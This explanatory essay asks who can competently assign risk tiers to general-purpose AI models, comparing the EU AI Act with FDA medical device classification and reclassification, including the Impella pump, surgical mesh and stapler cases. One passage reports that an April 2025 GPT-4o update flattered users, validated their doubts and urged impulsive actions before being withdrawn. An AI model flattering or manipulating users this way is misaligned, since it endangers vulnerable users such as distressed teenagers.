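# Who can competently assign risk levels to general-purpose AI models used in unforeseen ways?

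## What does it mean to assign a risk level, and why are general-purpose models hard to place?

A risk level is a legal category that determines how strict the duties on a product are. Governments sort medical devices, foods, banks and, more recently, artificial intelligence into such levels, also called tiers or classes. The maker of a product in the lightest level may only have to register it, while the maker of one in the strictest may have to convince an authority that it is safe and works before selling it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies this method to AI. It prohibits a handful of practices, imposes heavy duties on a list of uses such as hiring and credit scoring (the high-risk list in Annex III), requires some openness about chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems alone.

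This kind of sorting assumes that someone knows what the product is for. That assumption is weaker for general-purpose models, which can do many distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a general-purpose system, meaning a product built on one of these models and offered for many purposes. Nobody, including its maker, has a full list of what people do with it. That makes it doubtful that an administrative board can assign it the right risk level. Here, "administrative board" means any public agency, commission or expert panel that sets or advises on risk levels under powers from a legislature.

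### Why regulators use tiers

Regulators don't have enough staff to watch every product closely. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of risk tiers to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers wanted to relieve industry of rules they thought excessive and direct scarce resources to where they were most needed. Tiers are also fairer to manufacturers. A company that sells tongue depressors should not have to run the trials that a pacemaker needs, and an agency would learn little by requiring them.

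A tier system needs an object to classify (a product, a type of product, a company, a use), a criterion for telling the levels apart, someone with the power to decide, and a procedure for changing the decision later. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, describes five tasks for the regulator: define who or what is at risk, define how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, categorise it, and tie the category to institutions and resources. Testing helps with the assessment, but it cannot determine whose harm counts or how much of it to tolerate. Fry argues that the usual answers to those questions carry over dominant assumptions about whose interests matter most.

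European meat inspection, one of Fry's examples, shows how well the method can work. The object is an animal or a carcass. The criterion is danger to public health, which inspectors judge by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and a bad sign leads to further examination. Laboratories can detect these bacteria, and the only use of a carcass that matters is as food.

As a model's uses multiply, the procedure for changing its risk level matters more. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes planning for these changes from the start. Institutions would sort each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether errors are reversible. They would also set triggers in advance, so that certain incidents or new capabilities automatically bring stricter access rules, independent review or suspension. The proposal covers public institutions'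 own use of AI. A regulator would need a law allowing it to impose the same triggers on private companies.

### Risk is probability combined with severity

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), but it gives no formula for combining them. The simplest method is to multiply the two, which gives an expected amount of harm. However, multiplication treats a tiny chance of a death and a near-certainty of many small annoyances as equivalent if their products match. Most people do not see them that way, so a tier system also needs a judgement about whether to give more weight to probability or severity.

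Both the probability and the severity of harm depend on how a model is used. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot makes a factual mistake in 20 of every 1,000 replies. People who ask for a draft email catch nine in ten of these mistakes because they know what they meant to write, so 2 get through. People who ask about a blood test catch only one in ten because they don't know the subject, so 18 get through. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, but the probability of harm is nine times higher for the blood test questions, even before accounting for severity.

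In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) illustrate how severity depends on use with a model that occasionally writes a false summary. The risk may be low for a film review read for pleasure and high for a legal contract. They also explain why earlier AI gave regulators less trouble. Developers used to build one model for one problem, such as approving loans or detecting cancerous cells in images, so whoever governed the model also governed its use. A January 2024 commentary from Brookings, the US research institute, makes the same contrast with a lending model, which has fixed inputs, predicts only whether an applicant will repay, and is unlikely to be asked for medical advice.

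Even a long list of possible harms is not enough to set a risk level for a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups these models' risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, but states that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. Whoever assigns the level can learn from such a list what to look for, but also needs to know who is using the model and for what.

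### One chatbot, four uses

Four uses of a single chatbot make the difficulty concrete.

An office worker asks a general-purpose model to draft an email. This is a very ordinary use. Writing, which includes emails, documents, editing and translation, accounted for 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025, according to a study reported by Gizmodo. The worker reads the draft before sending it, and most errors lead to no more than a correction or an apology.

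A recruiter pastes sixty job applications into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), 58% of 1,500 US hiring managers said they use AI to screen applications, up from 35% in 2025. Resume Genius is in the CV business, and its figure covers all AI tools, so it doesn't show how many managers use a general chatbot. The harm from an unfair ranking falls on applicants, who are outside the conversation. An applicant in fifty-fifth place never sees the ranking and cannot contest it, and the recruiter has no easy way to notice if a name or a career break decided it.

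A patient uploads a lab result and asks what the numbers mean. A good explanation may prompt the patient to see a doctor instead of putting it off, but false reassurance may delay treatment and cause harm that a later correction can't undo.

A lonely teenager who talks to a general-purpose model every evening could be harmed even if no single reply is wrong, because the harm would build up over months of conversation.

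Surveys show that the last two uses are common among young people, though the figures differ considerably. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Among those who use AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% (roughly a third of all the children surveyed) had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The share who had discussed feelings or personal problems was 45% among AI users who often or sometimes feel lonely and 31% among the others. Common Sense Media leaves open whether lonely children seek out AI or heavy use crowds out better ways of coping. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 teenagers from autumn 2025, only 12% reported getting emotional support or advice from chatbots. The two results are compatible because "discussing feelings" is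 broader than "emotional support", and the surveys covered different ages and dates.

However, just under 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional matters, according to Euronews (2025). This use looks marginal if a regulator counts messages, but about one in eight teenagers use chatbots this way, even on Pew's lower figure.

The chatbot's level depends on how the board treats its different uses. If the board goes by the most common use, the patient and the teenager get only the protection suited to an email. If it goes by the most serious use, the office worker's writing aid needs the paperwork of a medical device. If it goes by the maker's own description, the maker can influence the level through its choice of words. Assessing each use separately fits the definition of risk best, but then the chatbot has no single level, and the board has to find out what the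 uses are.

Naming a sector is not enough to assign a risk level. Piorkowski and colleagues distinguish a use case, such as "hiring and promotion", from a use, such as analysing videos of job interviews, and from the context, which includes who sees the output. Laws tend to be written in terms of use cases, but hiring alone includes uses that clearly differ in risk. The Brookings commentary lists a model that rates applicants, one that summarises interviewers' notes, applicants who get help with a cover letter, and former bosses who get help with a reference.

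### Foreseeable uses, unforeseen uses and changing models

Regulators usually start from a product's intended purpose, roughly the use its maker describes in instructions and advertising. People depart from that purpose, often in ways the maker can predict. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The maker of a writing assistant can foresee that recruiters will paste in CVs, so the dispute is over who carries the duties when a maker expects a use but disclaims it in the small print. The category of misuse is itself hard to apply to a chatbot offered for nearly everything, because there is no narrow purpose to depart from.

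A use that neither the maker nor the regulator foresaw poses a different problem, because they cannot estimate the probability of harm from a use they have not thought of. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) explicitly includes tasks for which a system was not specifically trained in its definition of general-purpose systems. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think it is impossible to specify every use in advance. Fry, following Black, argues that some AI technologies therefore present deep uncertainty, in which no one can calculate either probability or impact, and that the language of risk does not fit them.

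Uses perhaps come as a complete surprise less often than this argument suggests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. Yet people had confided in chat programs since Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA in the 1960s. The kind of use was predictable, but the company misjudged how much of it there would be. The amount still matters, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows. A board that asks only whether a use is conceivable will miss a change in how common it is.

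Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that a system with a low risk rating can become dangerous without any technical change once someone builds it into a larger chain of decisions. This is hard to dispute, since a recruiter could use a writing aid to screen job applicants. Paz also argues that firms will split up or rebrand products to stay under a threshold. The paper is theoretical and has no case studies, so this second claim needs evidence from actual tier systems.

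The model can also change while the use stays the same. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to applicants for real US job postings. The applicants came in 24,024 pairs, identical except for a distinctively White or distinctively Black name. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the White names got a "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often. With every model from 2024 or later, the gap either disappeared or ran the other way, by as much as 3.01 points. Among OpenAI's models, it went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024, and then to no measurable gap in 2026. A regulator who wrote a safeguard against the 2023 model's bias would soon have been guarding against the wrong one. The trend across generations is less certain than the differences between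 models, because the study included only one model from 2023 and used a single prompt with one-word answers, which is a narrow stand-in for what recruiters do.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. That behaviour is a nuisance in a draft email but could be dangerous for a teenager in distress, so one update can greatly change the risk of one use and barely affect another. The AI Act has a concept for changes after release, "substantial modification", but it relies on comparison with the initial assessment of a high-risk system by its provider (whoever develops or markets it). A chatbot outside the high-risk list has no such assessment.

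### Two senses of competence

"Competent" can mean having the legal authority to decide or, in everyday use, knowing enough to decide well. The AI Act uses the legal sense in "national competent authority", which covers the bodies that a member state designates to supervise product assessors or to police the market. Designation is no evidence that a body's staff can evaluate a language model.

The people who know how a model is used may have no authority to assign its risk level. The Brookings commentary pointed out in 2024 that only the companies held the logs needed for a broad picture of use. OpenAI has since begun to publish some of this information. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 by topic. The data exclude enterprise accounts, so they would miss a recruiter ranking candidates on an employer's account, and the topic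 counts don't measure harm.

Different bodies have the legal authority to assign risk levels in each system examined here. For US medical devices, Congress wrote the classes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns types of device to them with advice from panels of outside experts. The FDA applies the same classes to medical software, after the maker first judges whether its program counts as a device. In the EU, the Parliament and the member states' governments wrote the high-risk list, and the European Commission can amend it. Each provider decides whether its own product falls under the list (self-classification), and national market surveillance authorities can check. The resulting duties will apply to most listed uses only from 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The AI Act puts the most capable general-purpose models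 in a separate, stricter category, "models with systemic risk", and the Commission decides which models belong in it. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which a scientific panel advises, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's overview of the Act.

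## How does the FDA put a medical device in a class, and who decides?

The United States has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments and told the FDA to assign the classes. The FDA classifies types of devices rather than individual products, according to its *Reclassification* page. A new blood pressure monitor therefore usually falls into the class that the FDA chose years ago for all such monitors.

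### What each class requires

Congress defined the classes by how much control it takes to give "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. The table paraphrases the definitions in the U.S. Code (*Classification of devices intended for human use*). Its examples for Classes II and III come from *Medical device risk (re)classification* (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023).

| Class | When a device belongs there | What the maker must do | Examples |
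|---|---|---|---|
| I | General controls are enough | Register, list the device, label it properly and follow good manufacturing practice; usually no FDA review before sale | Bandages, tongue depressors |
| II | General controls are not enough, but the FDA knows enough to write special controls | Meet the general controls and the special ones, such as performance standards or patient registries; usually obtain 510(k) clearance | Catheters, blood pressure monitors |
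| III | The FDA knows too little to rely on either kind of control, and the device supports life, matters greatly to health or may pose an unreasonable risk | Meet the general controls and obtain premarket approval, usually with clinical studies | Pacemakers, artificial heart valves |

A device's class depends on how much the FDA knows as well as how dangerous the device is. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation equipment sustains life by taking over from failing lungs or a failing heart outside the body. Mooghali and colleagues report that the FDA still put it in Class II because the agency judged that testing and labelling rules could control the risks.

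When the FDA has too little information to say whether any controls would work for a type of device, it puts the device in either the lowest or the highest risk class, depending partly on the maker's claims. The device goes into Class III, the highest, if its maker presents it as supporting life or as substantially important to health, or if it may pose an unreasonable risk. Otherwise it goes into Class I.

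The FDA also has to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable injury, for the patients and conditions of use on the label. The EU AI Act's definition of risk does not include benefit.

### Three routes to market

Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The maker of a Class III device submits studies, normally including clinical trials, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the device does what the maker claims when used as labeled.

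Most devices that the FDA reviews before sale take a lighter route called 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a device already legally on the market, called a predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Makers seldom need clinical evidence to show equivalence. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, concluded that Congress designed the process only to establish equivalence, not to test whether a device is safe and effective.

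The De Novo route, which Congress added in 1997, is for new types of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The maker may propose a class, and if it proposes Class II, it must also draft the special controls. The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide. If the FDA agrees, later devices can use the new device as their predicate.

### From a label to an order

Suppose a company wants to sell a clip that measures blood oxygen through the earlobe. FDA staff start with the intended use, which in a 510(k) review they must take from the company's proposed label. They then compare the clip with devices already on sale. Fingertip oxygen meters have the same intended use, so the company supplies data showing that the clip works as well at the ear as they do at the finger. If the data satisfy the staff, they send a clearance letter without convening an expert panel, and the clip takes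 the class of the fingertip meters.

Suppose the company claims that the clip can warn of an asthma attack, a use that no device on the market has. With no predicate, the clip falls into Class III. The company can apply for premarket approval, make a De Novo request or petition the FDA to reclassify the device. The De Novo procedure has no panel stage either, so FDA staff decide most classes on their own, using what the company sends them.

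For device types on sale before 1976, a classification panel recommended a class and the FDA then issued a regulation. A panel must also meet before the FDA changes the class of a type it has already classified. Consulting a panel is optional for newer types still in Class III by default, as the FDA (2018) set out in a procedural rule.

A panel that reviews a particular device needs at least two voting members with relevant clinical expertise and at least one who knows the technology. Consumer and industry representatives sit on the panel without a vote, and full-time FDA staff cannot be members. To choose the clinical experts, the FDA must know which disease or condition the device is for. This is easy for a heart pump, but the FDA would not know whom to invite for a general-purpose AI model that one person asks about a rash and another about a divorce.

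The panel only advises. To change the class of an already classified type, the FDA publishes a proposed order, holds the panel meeting, considers public comments and publishes a final order. No one below the director of the FDA's device centre can issue that order. Panels and the FDA rarely disagree. In a decade-long review of 26 old device types, Mooghali and colleagues found one disagreement, and in that case important evidence had arrived after the panel met. This agreement doesn't show that panels drive the decisions, because the FDA often brings its own recommendation to the meeting.

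### A new device starts in Class III

The 1976 law automatically puts all devices that are new since then and have no equivalent into Class III, "regardless of the risk they pose", according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, so a new kind of bandage would start in the same class as a new kind of heart valve.

The default is useful when nobody yet knows the risk, because the FDA does not have to estimate it. The device stays off the market until its maker produces the evidence. This delays harmless inventions, which is why Congress added the De Novo route. Once evidence arrives, FDA policy is to aim for the lowest class that still gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

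Makers have a reason to present an invention as a variation on something familiar, because this can let them avoid the default. The default also applies only to products that count as medical devices, so it does not cover a general-purpose product whose maker claims no medical purpose.

Timing is a bigger problem for general-purpose models. The default takes effect when a company brings a new device to the FDA. When users invent a new use for a product already on sale, nobody has to apply. A regulator could extend the default by keeping a general-purpose model off the market until its maker had shown every use to be safe, but no maker could identify every use.

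### How much evidence it takes to leave the default

Leaving Class III through De Novo requires evidence, but often not much. Researchers searched the FDA's public files and found decision summaries for 63 of the moderate-risk therapeutic devices that took this route from 2011 to 2019. Twelve had no pivotal study, the clinical study that normally forms the main basis for a decision. Another 15 had a pivotal study that failed to show at least one of the main results it was designed to show (its primary effectiveness endpoints). Together, these 27 devices make up 43% of the 63.

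That percentage combines different cases. Some of the studies that missed one main endpoint met another. In others, the FDA relied on the device being safer than alternatives such as drugs, or on analyses that researchers ran after seeing the results, which are weaker evidence. The studies met all of their primary safety endpoints. One of the devices without a pivotal study was a fertility planning program, for which a regulator might reasonably accept less evidence than for an implant.

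The FDA ordered a study after release for only one of the 63 devices, a powered exoskeleton that helps people with weak or paralysed legs to walk, which was later recalled after leg injuries. Of the 63, 32 became predicates for later 510(k) devices, typically within seven months, so a decision based on modest evidence could soon support several more products. Only six of the devices had recalls, none in the most serious category, but recalls are a poor guide to effectiveness because a treatment that does nothing may never prompt one.

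### How equivalence took a pump from outside the body into the heart

A device cleared as equivalent to an earlier one can also end up very different from the original, as happened with heart pumps. During open-heart surgery, a bypass machine keeps the patient's blood moving outside the body. Some of these machines push the blood with rollers, and others mostly use a spinning rotor. In 1979 a panel recommended Class III for the second type, the "nonroller" pumps, because they support life and can be hazardous even in proper use. The FDA agreed in 1980. However, makers of pre-1976 Class III types could keep using the 510(k) route until the FDA formally demanded premarket approval, and for these pumps the matter took 35 years to settle. *Cardiovascular Devices; Reclassification of Nonroller-Type Cardiopulmonary Bypass Blood Pumps* (2014), a proposed FDA order, recounts the history. In 1993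 the FDA proposed to demand approval. Manufacturers petitioned for Class II, a panel backed them in 1995, and the FDA withdrew its stalled proposal in 2004.

New pumps kept arriving in the meantime. In 2000 the FDA cleared the AB-180 XC pump, based on laboratory tests, as equivalent to two older bypass pumps, one of them from 1978. According to the clearance file, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, the pump still sat outside the body. It differed from the 1978 model in its impeller material, motor arrangement and single-use design.

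In 2008 the FDA cleared Abiomed's Impella 2.5 as equivalent to that pump (by then called the TandemHeart) and to several catheters. Abiomed's summary, *IMPELLA RECOVER LP 2.5 PERCUTANEOUS CARDIAC SUPPORT SYSTEM* (Innolitics' copy), lists three technological differences: pump location, certain materials and pump speed. The pump was now inside the patient. A doctor threads it through an artery in the groin and across the aortic valve into the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Abiomed supplied safety data from 129 patients, which is more than many 510(k) applicants do.

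It helped that Abiomed described the Impella's intended use as "partial circulatory support" for up to six hours, which was broad enough to cover both a pump beside the operating table and a pump in the heart. Congress had already recognized the problem with broad descriptions in 1997, when it told the FDA to publish principles for deciding when a specific use falls outside a general one. If a chatbot's maker describes it as a general assistant, almost any specific use would fall within that description.

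By 2014 the FDA had concluded that using the pumps to support a weak heart differed from using them for bypass. A pump in the heart could perforate it, heat the surrounding tissue or disturb the flow of blood, and the agency found no completed studies showing the pumps were effective for this use. The evidence for bypass was much better. An analysis that pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,868 patients found no significant difference in deaths between the rotor pumps and the roller pumps, which were already in Class II. The odds ratio was 1.05, where 1 means no difference, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1.88, so the trials could not rule out a sizeable difference either way.

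The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Cardiovascular Devices; Reclassification of Nonroller-Type Cardiopulmonary Bypass Blood Pumps* (2015), moved the pumps to Class II for bypass but kept them in Class III for temporary heart support, where makers now had to obtain premarket approval. The 2012 panel had taken the same view of both uses. The current regulation in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, still covers both uses under one section. The FDA could classify the two uses separately because it could name them and collect evidence on each.

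The FDA had already granted Abiomed its approval eleven weeks earlier. Innolitics' copy of the approval summary, *IMPELLA 2.5 System*, describes a randomised trial of 452 patients that compared the Impella with an older balloon pump. With 69% of the planned patients enrolled, 35.1% of the Impella group had suffered a major adverse event within 30 days, against 40.1% of the balloon group. The approved use was narrower than in 2008. It covered planned or urgent procedures to open blocked heart arteries in stable patients with severe disease and a weak heart, after a team including a surgeon had judged the procedure appropriate.

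Some patients may well have benefited from early access to the pump, and Abiomed never had to withdraw it over safety or effectiveness. But doctors used it for almost seven years on the basis of a comparison that could not have shown whether it worked.

A device can also inherit faults from its predicate. Mooghali and colleagues cite research that found a higher risk of the most serious recalls among 510(k) devices whose predicates had been recalled. The law bars a maker from using a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has ruled misbranded or adulterated, but a recall that a company starts itself does not trigger this ban.

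### Off-label use, with and without a doctor

One commenter warned that moving the bypass pumps to Class II would open an "enormous and dangerous loophole", because a company could get a pump cleared for bypass and doctors could then use it for heart support. The FDA replied that it generally regulates the use indicated by the party offering the device. Companies that did not want to apply for premarket approval had to take heart support off their labels.

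Doctors may generally use a legally marketed device off-label, meaning in ways its label does not mention, if they judge that a patient needs it. The maker may not promote those uses without the FDA's authorisation. The FDA has a limited power to look beyond the label. If a 510(k) device is reasonably likely to be used in an unlisted way that could cause harm, the head of the FDA's device centre can require a statement about that use on the label. The device still gets its clearance with that statement in place.

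The arrangement relies heavily on the doctor, who has training, examines the patient, can be sued and usually works in a hospital where colleagues notice when something goes wrong. It is still imperfect, even when specialists use an approved device. The FDA's notice *Abiomed Recalls All Impella Left Sided Blood Pumps* concerns patients who already had an artificial aortic valve put in by catheter. The pump could strike the valve's frame and damage its own blades, and the instructions did not adequately warn doctors about this.

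When someone uploads a lab result to a general-purpose chatbot, there is no clinician between the label and the patient. The user decides what to use the model for, operates it and bears the consequences, often without the knowledge to spot a wrong answer. The maker may have disclaimed medical use in its terms of service. Under the off-label approach, that disclaimer would go a long way towards settling the maker's position, but it would do little to protect the user.

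The FDA's method can work for products people use on their own. Millions of people take their own blood pressure, and the FDA classifies home monitors without much difficulty. A monitor does one thing, so its maker and the FDA can test whether ordinary people use it correctly and understand the result. The method becomes unreliable when users direct the product themselves and it can do almost anything.

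The FDA's power to require a warning about likely unlisted uses would carry over best to general-purpose AI. It would be easier to apply to a chatbot than to a pump, because the company can see in its logs what people ask for. But the warning would be less effective, because a cardiologist has professional reasons to read a heart pump's instructions, while a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night has probably never opened its terms of service.

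## How often has the FDA changed a device's class, and why?

The FDA has classified thousands of device types and rarely changes a class afterwards. It may usually get the class right the first time, or it may be slow to correct its mistakes. Which explanation is right matters for general-purpose AI models, because their risk levels would need revising as new uses appear.

### The legal steps

The FDA can reclassify a device type on its own initiative or after a petition from an interested person, but only if it has new information about the device. It must summarise the scientific evidence in a proposed order, which goes to a panel and the public before it becomes final. Congress introduced this procedure in 2012 to replace formal rulemaking.

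Moving a device from Class III to Class II requires evidence that general and special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and moving it from Class II to Class III requires evidence that they are not. Poor evidence therefore favours the existing class. A badly studied device can stay in Class II because the FDA cannot show that the controls fail, or in Class III because nobody can show that lighter controls would work.

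### What the official count includes

Congress also told the FDA in 2012 to publish its reclassifications every year. The FDA's table lists 43 from 2013 to 2025, 33 to a lower class and 10 to a higher one. The average is 3.3 a year, but there were 12 in 2016, eight in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. The table counts product codes, the three-letter labels that the FDA gives to types of device. *FDA Medical Device Product Codes* (Chen, 2026) counts 7,075 codes in the FDA's database in July 2026, so the FDA changes the class of about one code in 2,100 each year.

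Product codes are awkward to count because one type of device can have several. According to *US FDA Device Classification* (2023), a white paper from the consultancy Emergo by UL, the database had more than 6,500 codes but only about 1,700 regulation numbers, and some regulations covered more than 50 codes. The 43 reclassified codes fall under 35 regulations. Counted by regulation, the FDA made 2.7 changes a year, or one for every 630 regulations. The ten codes moved to a higher class fall under six regulations, because blood lancets (the small blades that people with diabetes use to prick a finger) account for four codes and surgical mesh for two. The other upward changes were for tanning lamps, instruments for implanting mesh, rapid flu tests and surgical staplers.

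The total also depends on how the FDA counts. An earlier version of its table mostly gave one entry to each decision, while the current version gives one to each code. The total for 2013 to 2021 is 28 changes in the earlier version and 38 in the current one, although the FDA had made no new decisions about those years. The count doubled from six to 12 for 2016 and from four to eight for 2021.

Mooghali and colleagues mention at least two downclassifications in early 2023, a year for which the FDA reports none. The two orders they cite classified two new software therapies for the first time, one for sleep disturbance in psychiatric conditions and one for gastrointestinal symptoms. Both had been in Class III only by default. The FDA (2023) explained in a similar order at the time that it treats such a De Novo decision as a device's initial classification, not as a change. Both figures are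 therefore correct, but the FDA's definition excludes many such decisions. At least 63 therapeutic devices left the default class through De Novo from 2011 to 2019, more than all the entries in the table.

The table also has no column for moves from Class II to Class I. The economist Parker Rogers, whose study of lowered classes is discussed below, identified a batch of device types that made this move in late 2019 because of a 2016 law. None of them appears in the table.

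### The devices left over from 1976

More than half of the 33 downward changes came from the FDA finishing a task Congress set in 1976, deciding the final class of high-risk device types already on the market. Mooghali and colleagues report that there were more than 170 such types. The FDA let their makers keep using the 510(k) route so that patients would not lose access to the devices. In 2009, 26 types, including the bypass pumps, still had no final class. The FDA then launched the 515 Program Initiative, named after the section of the law on premarket approval, and gave the last type its final class in 2019.

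The table below combines the outcomes in the FDA's *515 Project Status* with recall figures from Mooghali and colleagues. The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order from device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious and means that serious injury or death is reasonably likely.

| Outcome | Device types | Examples | Types with a Class I recall before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
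| Lowered to Class II | 10 | Blade-shaped dental implants, pedicle screws for the spine | 2 |
| Split between Class II and Class III | 6 | Balloon pumps, electroconvulsive therapy devices | 2 |
| Kept in Class III | 10 | Automated external defibrillators, metal-on-metal hip joints | 4 |

When the FDA kept these devices in Class III, their makers had to start obtaining premarket approval. The FDA made this decision for automated external defibrillators, the kind found in airports and gyms, in 2015. Over the previous three years, more than 40 recalls had affected more than 2 million of them. Some commenters warned that stricter review would raise costs and leave fewer defibrillators available, so the FDA gave manufacturers 15 extra months to apply. The count of reclassifications leaves out these decisions because the devices' class did not change.

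The FDA did not treat past recalls as a bar to lowering a class. Eighteen of the 26 device types had recalls before their final classification, including 88 Class I recalls in total, and the FDA lowered or split the class of 12 of those 18. This may have been reasonable in many cases, because a company can recall a device over an easily fixed fault, and widely used devices are recalled more often.

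However, the most serious recalls (Class I) were a warning sign. Of the 16 device types that the FDA lowered or split, four had a Class I recall beforehand, and three of those four had another afterwards. None of the other 12 had one afterwards. The numbers are small, but a regulator could have used this information at the time.

The intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help a weak heart, has the worst record. It had 18 Class I recalls before the FDA split the type in 2013 and has had 69 since. These figures don't account for how many pumps hospitals used, and they can't show that premarket approval would have caught the faults. Still, Mooghali and colleagues reasonably ask the FDA to justify publicly any decision to lower the class of a device with this history. They also suggest that the FDA require follow-up studies and set a threshold of recalls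 or study results at which it would consider raising the class again.

The panels disagreed with the FDA on only one of the 26 types, a chamber for treating wounds on the arms and legs with oxygen, which the FDA moved to a lower class in 2011. Their agreement on the rest is less reassuring because they lacked good evidence. Mooghali and colleagues reviewed the FDA's documents on its final decisions and found no decision that rested on a newly conducted clinical study, even though doctors had used many of these devices for decades.

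The devices had been on the market long enough to produce recalls and injury reports, but there were few good studies of them. Mooghali and colleagues propose that the FDA consider requiring two independent clinical studies before it convenes a panel. A company that already sells an old device through the 510(k) route has little reason to pay for them. A regulator that put a chatbot in a low risk tier and waited for evidence could also end up with few good studies unless it required them from the start.

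### A one-off check of the strictest class

In 2014 and 2015, FDA staff reviewed every product code with an active premarket approval from before 2010, the closest thing to an audit of the agency's earlier decisions. Until then, the agency had typically eased its demands for evidence from high-risk devices "on an ad hoc basis", according to its *Retrospective Review of Premarket Approval Application Devices* (2016). Staff used recalls, injury reports, published research and manufacturers' annual reports to judge whether the risks were now understood well enough for lighter rules. They left out newer codes because too little new information had accumulated.

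FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces Progress Regarding Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for PMAs* (2015) gives the first results, which cover 69% of the codes. The FDA proposed no change for about 96 codes. For another 21, it proposed to ask for less evidence before sale or to collect some of it later. It named another 21, about one in seven of the codes in these results, as candidates for Class II.

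By the end of 2025, only four of those 21 codes had appeared in the FDA's table of reclassifications:

- electrical stimulators for dry mouth, in 2015
- single-use internal condoms, in 2018
- medical image analyzers, in 2020
- an ultrasound device that treats glaucoma, in 2024

The other 17 include artificial saliva, which was in the same class as pacemakers. The FDA had not necessarily made up its mind about the candidates, and public comments or later evidence may have counted against some of them. But the glaucoma device waited nine years after the FDA had named it, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The agency had said it would prioritize candidates based on their importance for public health and its own resources.

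The review was limited to Class III, the strictest class, so it could only find devices whose class was too strict. The FDA has not published a comparable review of Classes I and II, which would contain any devices whose class is too lenient.

### Two devices that moved up

Surgeons inserted surgical mesh through the vagina to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place, a condition called prolapse. The mesh was in Class II. A 2018 news article by Lenzer in *The BMJ*, *FDA recommends “modernizing” review of devices in wake of global investigation*, cites research finding that 16% of mesh clearances relied on recalled predicates.

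The FDA warned doctors about complications from surgical mesh in October 2008. It called them rare, but by 2011 it had changed its mind after a sharp increase in reports, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The consumer group Public Citizen says more than 1,500 serious complications were reported for prolapse repairs from 2008 to 2010. In 2011 it asked the FDA to ban the mesh for this use, and an expert panel met the same year. The FDA refused the ban in 2014, proposed Class III instead, and issued its final orders in January 2016, more than seven years after the first warning. Makers then had until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. In April 2019, the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh for this use.

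The FDA's warnings led surgeons to use less mesh before the change of class did, but only after a second, more strongly worded warning. Mezher (2016), in *Use of Transvaginal Mesh Fell After Strongly-Worded FDA Safety Alert, Study Finds*, reports that the share of prolapse operations in New York that used mesh rose after the first warning, from 21% in 2008 to 30% in 2011, and fell to 23% by 2013 after the second.

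**Surgical staplers.** Staplers that surgeons use inside the body to close tissue and seal blood vessels were in Class I, so makers did not need FDA review before selling them. In March 2019 the FDA told health care providers that it had received more than 41,000 individual reports about staplers and staples from January 2011 to March 2018. These included 366 deaths, almost 9,000 serious injuries and more than 32,000 malfunctions (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Flags 41,000 Adverse Event Reports Linked to Surgical Staplers, Staples*). A report does not prove that the stapler was at fault, and some patients might have died anyway.

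Outsiders could not see the whole problem because the FDA had allowed manufacturers to report many malfunctions in summary form. According to MedDeviceGuide (2026), an industry website, a Kaiser Health News investigation found more than 56,000 additional reports in a database closed to the public.

After the letter, the FDA moved fairly quickly. It proposed Class II within weeks and held the panel meeting on 30 May 2019. It issued the final order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), in October 2021, two years and seven months after the letter. But the FDA had been receiving thousands of reports a year since at least 2011, so the correction took a decade if counted from those reports.

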